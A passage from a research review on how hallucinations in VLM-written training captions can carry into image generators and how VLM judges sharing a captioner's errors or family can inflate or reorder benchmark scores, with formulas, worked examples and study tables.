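| LLaVA | 118 | 17.0% | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 19.7% | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% |

Training on the VLM captions beat training on the original text on every topic, despite the captions' hallucinations. The captioner that hallucinated most even produced the best generator. However, the gap between the two VLMs is small enough to be chance if each prompt produced one image, and Share-Captioner's captions were also longer. The hallucination rate counts only objects, while the prompts also test positions, colours, numbers and states such as "open" or "empty", so a captioner that invents few objects could still get many colours wrong.

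GPT-4o both counted the hallucinations and graded the images. If it misreads some kind of content, it could miss errors involving that content in both tasks. The experiment supports the use of VLM captions in general, but it can't rule out shared errors.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the effects of different captions fade during fine-tuning. They started two generators from the same point, trained them on different captions and compared their predictions. The difference grew at first and then levelled off, so the effects did not fade, at least over the length of this run.

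Cheng and colleagues compared three captioners on 118,000 photographs from COCO, and their results fit the idea that accuracy matters most. The captioner uform mentioned the most objects per caption (6.5) but was the least accurate (83%), and the generators trained on its captions were the weakest. LLaVA mentioned 4.9 objects per caption with 91% accuracy, and the generators trained on its captions were the best. However, Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy with another version of LLaVA, which they acknowledge might have favoured LLaVA's captions.

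More recent experiments confirm that the choice of captioner matters, but they don't show why. *i1* compares five Qwen VLMs by having each caption the images in ImageNet-22K, a collection of nearly 14 million, and training the same generator on each set of captions. The choice of captioner substantially affected the benchmark scores. However, VLMs graded these results too, and the captions that led to higher scores tended to be longer.

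The same team tested one source of caption errors. Developers often crop images to a square before training, so a captioner that receives the full image may describe objects that the crop removes. A generator trained with captions of the full images scored 83.2 on DPG-Bench, compared with 83.7 for one trained with captions of the cropped images. On another benchmark, the full-image captions gave slightly better results. These errors apparently do little harm, perhaps because a crop can remove almost any object and so doesn't consistently link a word to the wrong image content.

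### Mixed captions and later repairs

Developers often mix captions from different captioners, mainly to avoid training a generator on one captioner's style rather than to address systematic errors. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) trained four generators on ImageNet, each with captions from a different captioner, and a fifth with a random mix of all four. The mix produced images that best matched their prompts according to LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for long texts. But it scored worst on a measure of how closely the images resemble real ones, at 8.0 compared with 5.2 for the best single captioner (lower is better).

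The test favoured the mix, because the test prompts also came from all four captioners in equal shares. The experiment therefore shows that a generator trained on mixed captions handles varied wording better. LongCLIP scores on ordinary prompts can't show whether it also makes fewer systematic errors.

The *Boogu-Image-0.1* team measured how accurately several VLMs described counts, spatial relations, attributes, style and visible text, then used the best VLM and instructions for each aspect and merged the outputs into one caption. This should remove errors that only some of the VLMs make, but errors made by the best VLM for each aspect will remain in the merged caption. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps several captions per image. When web text matches the image moderately well, the captioner receives both, so that names and other details survive. For images of rendered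 text, the *i1* team gave the captioner the correct wording, so the captioner has little need to read the text from the picture.

Yu and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of hallucinations without rewriting any captions. They had LLaVA estimate how likely each word was from the preceding words, without the image. A word that is easy to predict this way may reflect common word patterns instead of the picture, so they gave it less weight in training. The average score rose by 1.5 points for both captioners. With LLaVA's captions, though, the share of images with the right number of objects fell from 21% to 12%, so giving predictable words less weight can also remove useful information.

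Later fine-tuning on correct captions repairs some of the damage. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their damaged generators on up to 10,000 clips with perfect captions. If the original captions had omitted only 10% of the attributes, the generators recovered fully. If 10% of the stated attributes had been wrong, tuning on 5,000 clips recovered about half of the lost quality in clips with one letter. If 30% had been wrong, the same tuning recovered 43% in clips with one letter but only 11% in clips with three. If half or more had been wrong, tuning had almost no effect.

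For a systematic error, the choice of tuning images would matter as well as their number. A few thousand correct captions of cups on plain tablecloths would not contradict the wrong link for striped tablecloths. To include images that do, developers would have to know about the fault or pick them by chance.

### Do particular faults carry over?

The experiments so far measure overall quality, but a shared blind spot requires a particular fault in the captions to reappear in the output of a model trained on them.

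OpenAI's account of DALL-E 3 describes likely cases. The generator had trouble with left and right, which Betker and colleagues traced to their captioner, and it was also unreliable at drawing specific plants and animals. According to a summary by Why Try AI, OpenAI expected the plants and animals to improve once the captioner hallucinated less. A random error, such as giving one kind of flower a different wrong name each time, slightly blurs what the generator learns for each of those names, while a systematic error, such as always giving it the same wrong name, teaches the generator to draw the wrong flower for that name.

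Not every weakness of a generator comes from its captions. OpenAI fine-tuned DALL-E 3's captioner to describe visible text, but *DALLE 3 Explained* notes that DALL-E 3 still sometimes failed to render text correctly. A weakness shared by captioner and generator therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the captions caused it.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, measured inheritance more directly, but in captioning models rather than image generators. They fine-tuned the captioner BLIP on each of four sets of captions for the COCO training images, one written by people and three that language models had enriched with more detail. They then counted how many captions mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture.

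| Source of the training captions | Training captions with an absent object | New captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| People (COCO) | 0% | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 20.7% | 21.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, which is good evidence that the models inherited a tendency to hallucinate. Hirota and colleagues also conclude that the models amplify it, but the first row makes that less clear. Even the model trained on human captions invented objects in 4.7% of its captions, so an increase of about four points may be BLIP's own error rate. The results for gender are similar. The enriched captions gave the wrong gender in 1.4% to 3.2% of cases, and the models trained on them did so in 3.4% to 4.8%. But the model trained on human captions also gave the wrong gender in 3.1% of cases.

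Hirota and colleagues found that omissions can be systematic too. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags much more reliably in images of men than in images of women, while the human captions showed almost no difference. A generator trained on such captions would be trained on too many examples that pair the word "handbag" with men, even if every caption were true. This is an inference, since the study did not train a generator.

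Some evidence suggests that a captioner's habits can affect generated images, though it comes from using captions as prompts, not as training data. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) used captions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as prompts for existing image generators, then trained a classifier to identify the captioner from the generated image. For images from FLUX.1-schnell, the classifier was right 49.85% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It may have relied on harmless differences, such as how much detail each captioner includes, so the result does not show that errors carry over.

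## When do shared errors make a score overstate prompt fidelity?

When a judge grades images from a generator that has learned its captioner's mistake, the gap between the score and prompt fidelity depends on how many images are correct, how many of those the judge passes, and how many of the wrong ones it passes.

### The score formula

Let a be the prompt fidelity. The true pass rate, s, is the share of correct images that the judge passes, and the false pass rate, f, is the share of wrong images that it passes. The score is then

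S = s·a + f·(1 − a)

The first part comes from correct images and the second from wrong ones. A perfect judge has s = 1 and f = 0, so its score equals the fidelity.

The formula is much older than AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and connects it with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula also works for methods such as VQAScore that score each image between 0 and 1, if s is the average score of the correct images and f is the average score of the wrong ones.

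Subtracting a from the score gives the inflation:

S − a = f·(1 − a) − (1 − s)·a

Wrong images that pass raise the score, and correct images that fail lower it. If a is the true fidelity, s the share of correct images that pass, and f the share of wrong images that pass, the score is too high when a is below f / (1 − s + f) and too low when a is above it. For a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the crossover is at 80%. This judge gives a generator with 50% fidelity a score of 57.5%, and one with 90% fidelity a score of 87.5%. It underrates the second generator, despite passing a fifth of all wrong images, because that generator makes few wrong images. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same reversal for language models that judge text.

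### Marking the cups

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the captioner always described a cup on a striped tablecloth as being on the left. A generator trained on those captions was right for 83.3% of "left" prompts. If it draws 600 images for such prompts, 500 are correct and the other 100 show a cup on the right, on a striped tablecloth.

If the captioner is also the judge, it misreads those 100 images just as it misread the photographs. It passes all 600, so the score is 100% and the inflation is 16.7 points. A different judge, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, passes 475 correct images and 20 wrong ones. Its score is 82.5%, slightly below the true figure.

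Testing the captioner on the original photographs would not have revealed the problem. When asked whether the cup is on the left, it wrongly answers "yes" for 100 of the 500 right-hand cups, a false pass rate of 20%, the same as the other judge's. It also recognises every left-hand cup, so it would look like the better judge. But on the generator's images its false pass rate is 100%, because all the wrong images are of the kind it misreads. A false pass rate depends on the generator as well as the judge, so a rate measured on other pictures can be badly wrong.

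Most captioners and judges share only some of their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that each accepted or rejected the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

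For the cups, the false claim is "the cup is on the left", said of a right-hand cup. If the generator's wrong images all come from the captioner's errors, f is the share of those errors that the judge repeats, which is the expression above divided by the captioner's error rate p₁. When both models have the same error rate p, this simplifies to

f = p + ρ·(1 − p)

With p = 0.20, the false pass rate f is 0.20 if the errors are unrelated, doubles to 0.40 if ρ is only 0.25, and reaches 1 if the errors are identical. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 open language models, after adjusting for how readily each model called claims true. The study used only text claims, so the correlation for captioners and judges could be quite different.

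### From a score to a gain

Developers often use a benchmark to show that a new generator is better than an old one. With a prime marking the new generator's values, the reported gain is

S′ − S = (s − f)(a′ − a) + (f′ − f)(1 − a′) + (s′ − s)a′

The first term is the real gain multiplied by s − f. The second is the increase in score that the new generator gets if the judge passes its wrong images more often than the old generator's. The third is the same for correct images. The reported gain is larger than the real one when the second and third terms add up to more than (1 − s + f)(a′ − a), the part of the real gain that the first term leaves out.

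In the following invented comparison, fidelity rises from 60% to 62% and s stays at 0.95.

| | Old generator | New generator, f unchanged | New generator, f doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fidelity | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| False pass rate (f) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score | 65.0% | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Real gain | – | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Reported gain | – | 1.5 points | 9.1 points |

When f doubles, only 1.5 points of the 9.1-point gain come from better images. The other 7.6 come from wrong images that the judge now passes. The new generator could even have been much worse than the old one without scoring lower, since with f at 0.40 its fidelity could fall to 45.5% before its score dropped below 65.0%.

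When f stays the same, the judge's errors hide part of the improvement. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains the same effect in medical trials, where misclassifying patients equally often in both groups makes the treatment look less effective than it is. Judge error alone is therefore no reason to think that a reported gain is too large. The errors have to favor the new generator, and in this comparison a small change in f is enough. If f rises from 0.20 to just above 0.213, the reported gain is larger than the real one.

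### Why the false pass rate would rise

The false pass rate f can rise even when the judge stays the same, because f is an average over different kinds of wrong images. If a judge passes every wrong image in its blind spot and 10% of all other wrong images, f is 0.20 when one in nine wrong images falls in the blind spot and 0.40 when one in three does.

New captions from a related captioner could cause such a shift if they corrected many of the generator's old errors but trained it to make a new one. In the comparison above, wrong images outside the blind spot would fall from 35.6% to 25.3% of all images, and those inside it would rise from 4.4% to 12.7%. Fidelity would rise by only two points, but the judge's score would reflect most of the drop in errors outside the blind spot and none of the increase inside it.

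However, f can rise without the score overstating the gain. If the new generator corrects only errors outside the blind spot and its fidelity rises from 60% to 84%, a larger share of the remaining wrong images is in the blind spot, and f rises to 0.35. The score rises from 65.0% to 85.4%, a gain of 20.4 points, while the real gain is 24 points. Replacing a wrong image with a correct one adds at most one pass, so these replacements alone cannot make the score overstate the gain. For that to happen, the new generator must also make more wrong images that the judge passes, or correct images that the judge recognises more easily, and a captioner's systematic error can cause both.

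### When the ranking survives

If s and f are the same for every generator, the score is f + (s − f)·a. As long as s is larger than f, the score rises with fidelity, so the judge ranks the generators correctly even though their scores are wrong. The gaps between scores are smaller than the gaps in fidelity, which makes small differences harder to tell from chance.

Two studies of image judges found errors that mostly left rankings unchanged. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generators apply knowledge about the world, had people check a judge's verdicts on five generators. Correcting the errors they found left the leader in first place and moved no generator more than one place, though one place can matter among only five. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that a VLM judge ranked images much as people did but was too lenient about visual flaws such as unreadable text.

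### When the worse generator wins

A judge with unequal errors can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose a second generator was trained on correct captions of the same 1,000 photographs and draws every cup on the correct side. The model that captioned the first generator's training images judges both generators.

| | Trained on the captioner's captions | Trained on correct captions |
|---|---|---|
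| "Left" prompts: fidelity | 83.3% | 100% |
| "Left" prompts: score | 100% | 100% |
| "Right" prompts: fidelity | 100% | 100% |
| "Right" prompts: score | 100% | 80% |
| Average fidelity | 91.7% | 100% |
| Average score | 100% | 90% |

For "right" prompts, the second generator puts a fifth of its cups on striped tablecloths, as in the photographs. The judge classifies these cups as being on the left and fails the images. The first generator doesn't produce such images because no training caption paired the word "right" with a striped tablecloth. The judge therefore favors the first generator both by passing its wrong images and by failing the second generator's correct ones. Like the 83.3%, these figures assume that the generators reproduce their training data exactly.

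Such reversals happen with language models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points, at 76.6% against 71.8%, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen's. They received only the reasoning, not the final answer, so they may have failed some correct answers because the explanation was poor.

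One of the two judges was Gemma 4 31B, a newer model from Gemma 3's family, and it still underrated Gemma 3. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the judge favored a model from its own family. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama-3.1-70B did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

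Goel and colleagues also found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like the judges' own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Similar mistakes may therefore be a better warning sign than a shared model family. Unequal errors can also bias comparisons in medicine, in either direction. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the direction depended on whether the test detected a larger share of cases among vaccinated or unvaccinated people.

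### Strict judges and prompts outside the blind spot

The captioner and judge can also both underuse a description. If neither applies the word "chasing" to a still picture, the generator learns little about the word and the judge marks even correct images as wrong, so the score is too low. The verb scores in GenEval 2, where the judge's average was less than half of people's, may be an example. Even if the judge gave wrong images no credit, the formula implies that it gave correct ones an average score of at most 0.48. However, there is no evidence that the generators' captioners had the same fault.

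As generators improve, a judge's mistaken rejections of correct images affect the score more. At 95% fidelity, a judge that passes every wrong image can inflate the score by at most 5 points, while a judge that fails a tenth of the correct images lowers it by up to 9.5. Shared errors that make the judge pass wrong images can therefore raise the best generators' average scores only slightly, but they can still change which of two generators ranks higher when they are a point or two apart.

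A blind spot affects only the prompts that involve it, so a judge that confuses left and right is harmless on a benchmark that asks only about colours. If 5% of a benchmark's prompts are like the "left" prompts for cups, inflating their scores by 16.7 points adds only 0.8 points to the overall score. Separate scores for each kind of content, such as position or counting, would show the problem much more clearly than the average.

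### Correlated errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. One set of answers covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered incorrectly.

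| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM, 71 models | 60% | 33.3% |

After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on HELM. The Hugging Face figure is also adjusted for other features, such as architecture. Accurate models agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

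The comparison with random choice makes the models' agreement on wrong answers look somewhat more suspicious than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so unrelated models could choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two accurate models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Some of the models then served as judges, with their own answers as the answer key. Another model's answer passed if it matched the judge's. The judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves and overrated models that were less accurate, in some cases especially those from the judge's own company.

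Suppose models are scored on 100 questions by how often they agree with a judge that answers 80 correctly. A weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, it scores 72% instead of its true 60%. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including all of the judge's 80. It gets no credit for the 10 that only it answers correctly. If it shares the judge's wrong answer on 6 of the 10 that both miss, it scores 86% instead of its true 90%.

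The weaker model has an advantage only because its errors correlate with the judge's. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be right on 48 questions and both would be wrong on 8. With four options per question, they would choose the same wrong answer on about a third of those 8, so the weaker model would score roughly 51%, well below its true accuracy.

More recent studies have found similar overlap among models that grade other models' work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a judge that picks from fixed answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would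 almost never happen if their errors were independent. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

### What changes with images

These results show that models from different developers can share many errors, but several features of the text experiments have no counterpart in image generation:

- In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the judge and the other model answer the same question. A generator answers nothing. The captioner's error reaches the judge only if the generator learns it and still draws it after guidance and fine-tuning.
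- A judge that uses its own answers as the key cannot reward a model for knowing more than it does. An image judge can recognise a correct picture that no generator could reliably draw, so there is no reason to expect it to underrate every strong generator.
- A yes-or-no judge has only one way to be wrong. If captioner and judge both misread a cup's position, they automatically give the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often they misread the same images.
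- All the language models answered identical questions. Each generator makes its own images, so one generator may run into the judge's blind spot far more often than another.

The closest evidence on shared visual errors comes from VLMs answering questions about pictures. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, gave 17 VLMs from eight families about 20,000 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark and correlated their accuracy question by question. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Some models in the same family were nearly copies, such as differently tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which probably raised the within-family figure. Hard questions raise both figures because all the models tend to fail on them.

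Those VLMs did not judge generated images, for which the false pass rate also depends on how the images were generated and selected. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), for example, a VLM judge passed many wrong images that another VLM had selected, so its scores missed much of a difference that people could see.

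## Do judges from the captioner's family miss more than other judges?

A judge from the captioner's family may pass many wrong images because it is lenient or weak. If a judge from the Qwen family passes 10 percentage points more of the wrong images than a judge from Google's Gemma family for every generator, the captions don't explain the difference. A family effect would be an extra difference that appears only for generators trained on Qwen captions.

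Together, the studies below make it unlikely that using a judge from the captioner's family changes a generator's average score by much, but they don't rule out a small effect. None of them measures the effect directly, which would require generators trained on different captioners' text, judges from different families, and people's verdicts on the same images. Some change the judge or compare it with people, but use existing generators. Others vary both captioner and judge, but the judge checks captions of real photographs, so no generator is involved.

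### Does a related judge give a generator higher scores?

*DETAILMASTER* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on 4,116 prompts, averaging 285 tokens (words or pieces of words), that describe many objects and people along with their features, positions and relationships. An object detector and a VLM judge both look for each object or person in the picture. If both find it, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about its details. The main judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Jiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation of 13 generators with InternVL3-9B, a VLM with a different architecture.

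They wanted to know whether the Qwen judge favoured Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is also Qwen2.5-VL. The change of judge bears on the captioner too, if Qwen2.5-VL wrote Qwen-Image's captions, as its developers' example suggests. These are the results for five generators in the two categories that depend most on layout:

| Generator | Positions, Qwen judge | Positions, InternVL3 | Relationships, Qwen judge | Relationships, InternVL3 |
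|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 47.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT Image-1 | 53.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.7% | 69.3% | 50.8% | 77.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 41.6% | 67.1% | 47.5% | 74.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.6% | 59.3% | 40.0% | 67.2% |

Qwen-Image did no worse against its rivals when InternVL3 replaced the Qwen judge, which is from Qwen-Image's own family. It beat GPT Image-1 in three of the benchmark's eight categories with the Qwen judge and in seven with InternVL3. InternVL3 also gave Qwen-Image a higher score than the Qwen judge did in all eight categories, but that means little on its own because InternVL3 scored nearly every model higher. Jiao and colleagues attribute the higher scores to InternVL3's tendency to answer "yes" when a feature is unclear.

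Some of that change has more to do with GPT Image-1 than with Qwen-Image. On relationships, Qwen-Image's score rose by 26.5 points, about as much as those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, while GPT Image-1's rose by only 19.4. On positions, however, Qwen-Image gained more than any of the other four models.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the Qwen judge has no bias towards Qwen-Image. Their results are hard to reconcile with a large bias of that kind. But nobody checked the generated images by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. InternVL3 may have passed more of Qwen-Image's misplaced objects, or the Qwen judge may have failed objects that were in the right place. If both judges misread the same images, replacing one with the other would not reveal it. Qwen models also supplied much of the detail in the prompts, and changing the judge does not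 remove that overlap. Three of the researchers disclose that they work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen-Image.

A judge's family is also a poor guide to how strict the judge is. When Jiao and colleagues switched from a larger judge to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from the same family, Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for relationships rose from 40.0% to 51.9%.

Kamath and colleagues collected people's verdicts, but they report scores for each generator from only one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. This judge is a later model from the same family as Qwen-Image's likely captioner. Their data can show whether the judge overrates Qwen-Image more than it overrates the other seven generators.

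| Generator | Elements: people | Elements: judge | Gap | Whole prompt: people | Whole prompt: judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | +7.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | +2.7 |
| SDXL | 45.3 | 50.1 | +4.8 | 4.3 | 9.1 | +4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 64.5 | 66.3 | +1.8 | 14.0 | 21.3 | +7.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | +1.9 | 14.3 | 22.8 | +8.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | +0.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 | +5.8 |
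| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | −0.8 | 16.0 | 23.1 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | −1.2 | 26.8 | 33.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | −1.6 | 31.0 | 44.6 | +13.6 |

For whole prompts, the judge scored every generator higher than people did. Qwen-Image's gap is typical, and the gap for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is almost twice as large. But the judge's score here is the geometric mean, not a pass rate, so a generator whose failures mostly contain a single error will have a large gap even if the judge notices every error.

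The scores for single elements avoid most of this problem. On these, the judge overrated the weakest generators and slightly underrated the strongest, as the score formula implies for a judge with the same error rates for every generator. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.13, the formula reproduces all eight of the judge's scores to within 1.1 points. Qwen-Image and Gemini both score 0.6 points above the formula's values, so there is no sign that the judge treats the generator from its own family differently.

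This test is insensitive, though. People found 18% of Qwen-Image's elements wrong, so raising the judge's false pass rate for that generator from 0.13 to 0.18 would add only 0.9 points to its score. The scatter among the eight generators is large enough to hide that difference. A judge could even pass every error of one rare kind without visibly changing the total score.

Google's models allow a similar comparison. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether an image meets individual requirements of its prompt, such as a material or a facial expression. They tested this judge on 1,200 such requirements, 120 for each of ten generators. Five people also judged each one without knowing which generator had made the image, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

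Gemini scored all ten generators lower than people did, by 1.8 points on average. The gap was 1.7 points for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 0.8 for its Imagen 4.0 Ultra. Google's two generators had an average advantage over the other eight of less than one requirement in 120. The largest gap was 5.0 points, for FLUX.2-dev, which fell from fourth place to sixth. Wang and colleagues do not report which captioners these generators learned from, so the comparison tests for favouritism towards generators from the judge's own company and only indirectly for errors shared with a captioner.

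Wang and colleagues also gave the same 1,200 items to GPT-5.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The rankings from Gemini and GPT-5.6 each correlated at 0.96 with people's ranking, and the ranking from Qwen2.5-VL correlated at 0.90. They take this as evidence that comparisons between generators are reliable across judge families. But people's scores for the ten generators range from 60.8% to 94.2%, and most judges could put such different generators in roughly the right order.

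Another measure, Kendall's τ, falls as a judge puts more pairs of generators in the wrong order. It was 0.91 for Gemini and GPT-5.6, or two wrong pairs out of 45, and 0.78 for Qwen2.5-VL, or about five. Wang and colleagues do not list the pairs that the Qwen judge reversed or its score for each generator, so Qwen-Image may have gained a place or two from this judge or, just as possibly, lost some.

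### Does a related judge overlook errors in captions?

A generator may learn its captioner's errors imprecisely or not at all. Leaving the generator out makes it easier to test one part of the problem, whether a VLM misses mistakes in descriptions that it or another model in its family wrote.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used 12 VLMs as both captioners and judges. Each VLM wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, making 1,296,000 scores in total.

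A model that gives its own captions high scores may be right, because its captions may be good. Koyama and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores in two steps. Let Φᵢⱼ be the average score that judge j gave to captioner i:

1. For each judge, subtract the mean of its 12 averages and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences between lenient and strict judges.
2. For each captioner, do the same with the 12 adjusted values it received. This removes differences in the quality of the captions.

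The result, φᵢⱼ, is the number of standard deviations by which judge j's rating of captioner i differs from the average judge's rating. When i and j are the same model, a positive value means the model rated its own captions higher than the average judge did.

All 12 models had positive φ values for their own captions, whether or not the human-written captions were included. Without those, φ ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B-D to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 1.12. These values cannot be converted into percentage points of inflation, because with 12 judges φ cannot exceed about 3.3, and it comes close to that limit whenever 11 judges agree and one differs from them, even slightly.

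The preferences within families were less consistent. Four of the VLMs contain a language model from the Qwen family. Excluding self-preference, their preferences for each other were positive in 9 of 12 cases, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30), which inherited parts of its design or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, and their developers have not disclosed anything that would explain it.

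It is also unclear how much of this would apply to generated images. A model may simply give higher scores to wording it would have produced itself. Koyama and colleagues suspect something similar, since earlier research found that language models give higher scores to text to which they assign high probability. This would not favour one image generator over another, because all generators get the same prompts and the judge is given only their images.

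A model may also misread a photograph the same way when writing a caption and when scoring it. That kind of error could well recur when the model grades generated images. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives, added a beekeeper who was not in the picture, and then gave the caption a perfect score. Most other judges gave it a lower score than usual. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave that caption 94 out of 100. The averages combine both kinds of preference, so they do not show how common such repeated misreadings are.

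Oh and colleagues come closer to the needed comparison because their judges decided whether individual claims were true. Qwen3.5-397B split the first 64 words of each caption into small claims about such things as objects, attributes, relations and counts. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma 4 31B then each judged whether the image supported each claim. The table shows the share of claims that each judge found unsupported in five sets of captions for the same 4,494 web images.

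| Captions | Qwen judge | Gemma judge | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, very short | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, plain instruction | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, the team's own instruction | 3.0% | 6.6% | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.9% | 9.7% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| PixelProse | 12.9% | 16.1% | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Both judges put the five sets in the same order, and the Gemma judge flagged more claims in every set. The study covers 14 sets of captions from five image collections, and the differences in points show no family effect. On average, the Gemma judge's rate was 3.1 points higher than the other judge's, both for the eight sets by Qwen captioners and for the six by other captioners.

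In relative terms, however, the judges differed more on the Qwen captions. The Gemma judge flagged about twice as many claims as the Qwen judge in those captions, but only 25% to 40% more in the captions from LLaVA-NeXT and PixelProse.

The right comparison depends on whether Gemma's additional flags are correct. If Gemma wrongly flags an extra 3% of true claims, its flag rate will be about 3 points higher for every captioner, since most claims are true. In that case, the Qwen judge would not be especially bad at finding errors in Qwen captions. But if all of Gemma's flags are correct, the family effect would be strong, since the Qwen judge would have missed at least 55% of the errors in the captions written with the team's own instruction and at least 20% of those in PixelProse.

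Oh and colleagues also had people check 137 of the claims without telling them where each claim came from. Of these, 71 came from the captions written with the team's own instruction, and no annotator rejected any of them. If 6.6% of such claims were wrong, as the Gemma judge's rate suggests, a random sample of 71 would contain no wrong claims less than 1% of the time. This points towards false alarms by Gemma. However, the annotators answered "uncertain" in 20% of their judgments on these captions, and some of those claims may have been wrong. The sample also had similar numbers of claims of each type, unlike the captions themselves.

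For 43 claims, the annotators' answers were clear enough to compare with the judges' answers:

| Agreement with people | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own Qwen captions | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Captions from the other sets | 82.5% | 80.7% |

The Qwen judge did slightly worse than Gemma on the team's Qwen captions and slightly better on the rest, as we would expect if judges miss more errors in captions from their own family. But each figure has a standard error of 11 to 15 points, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Several hundred more human labels on the claims where the two judges disagree would probably answer the question for captions, but they wouldn't show what happens after a generator has learned from those captions.

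The study has one more overlap between its models, because a Qwen model chose the claims for both judges. Neither judge could check a caption claim that this model left out. The method also cannot detect anything the captioner failed to mention.

### How much do judges from other families miss?

An unrelated judge is useful as a check only if it catches errors that the related judge misses. Wang and colleagues' validation shows how many errors three judges missed on generated images that nobody had selected with a judge's help. People accepted 992 of the 1,200 items and rejected 208.

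| Judge | Correct items passed (s) | Wrong items passed (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 904 of 992 (91%) | 68 of 208 (33%) |
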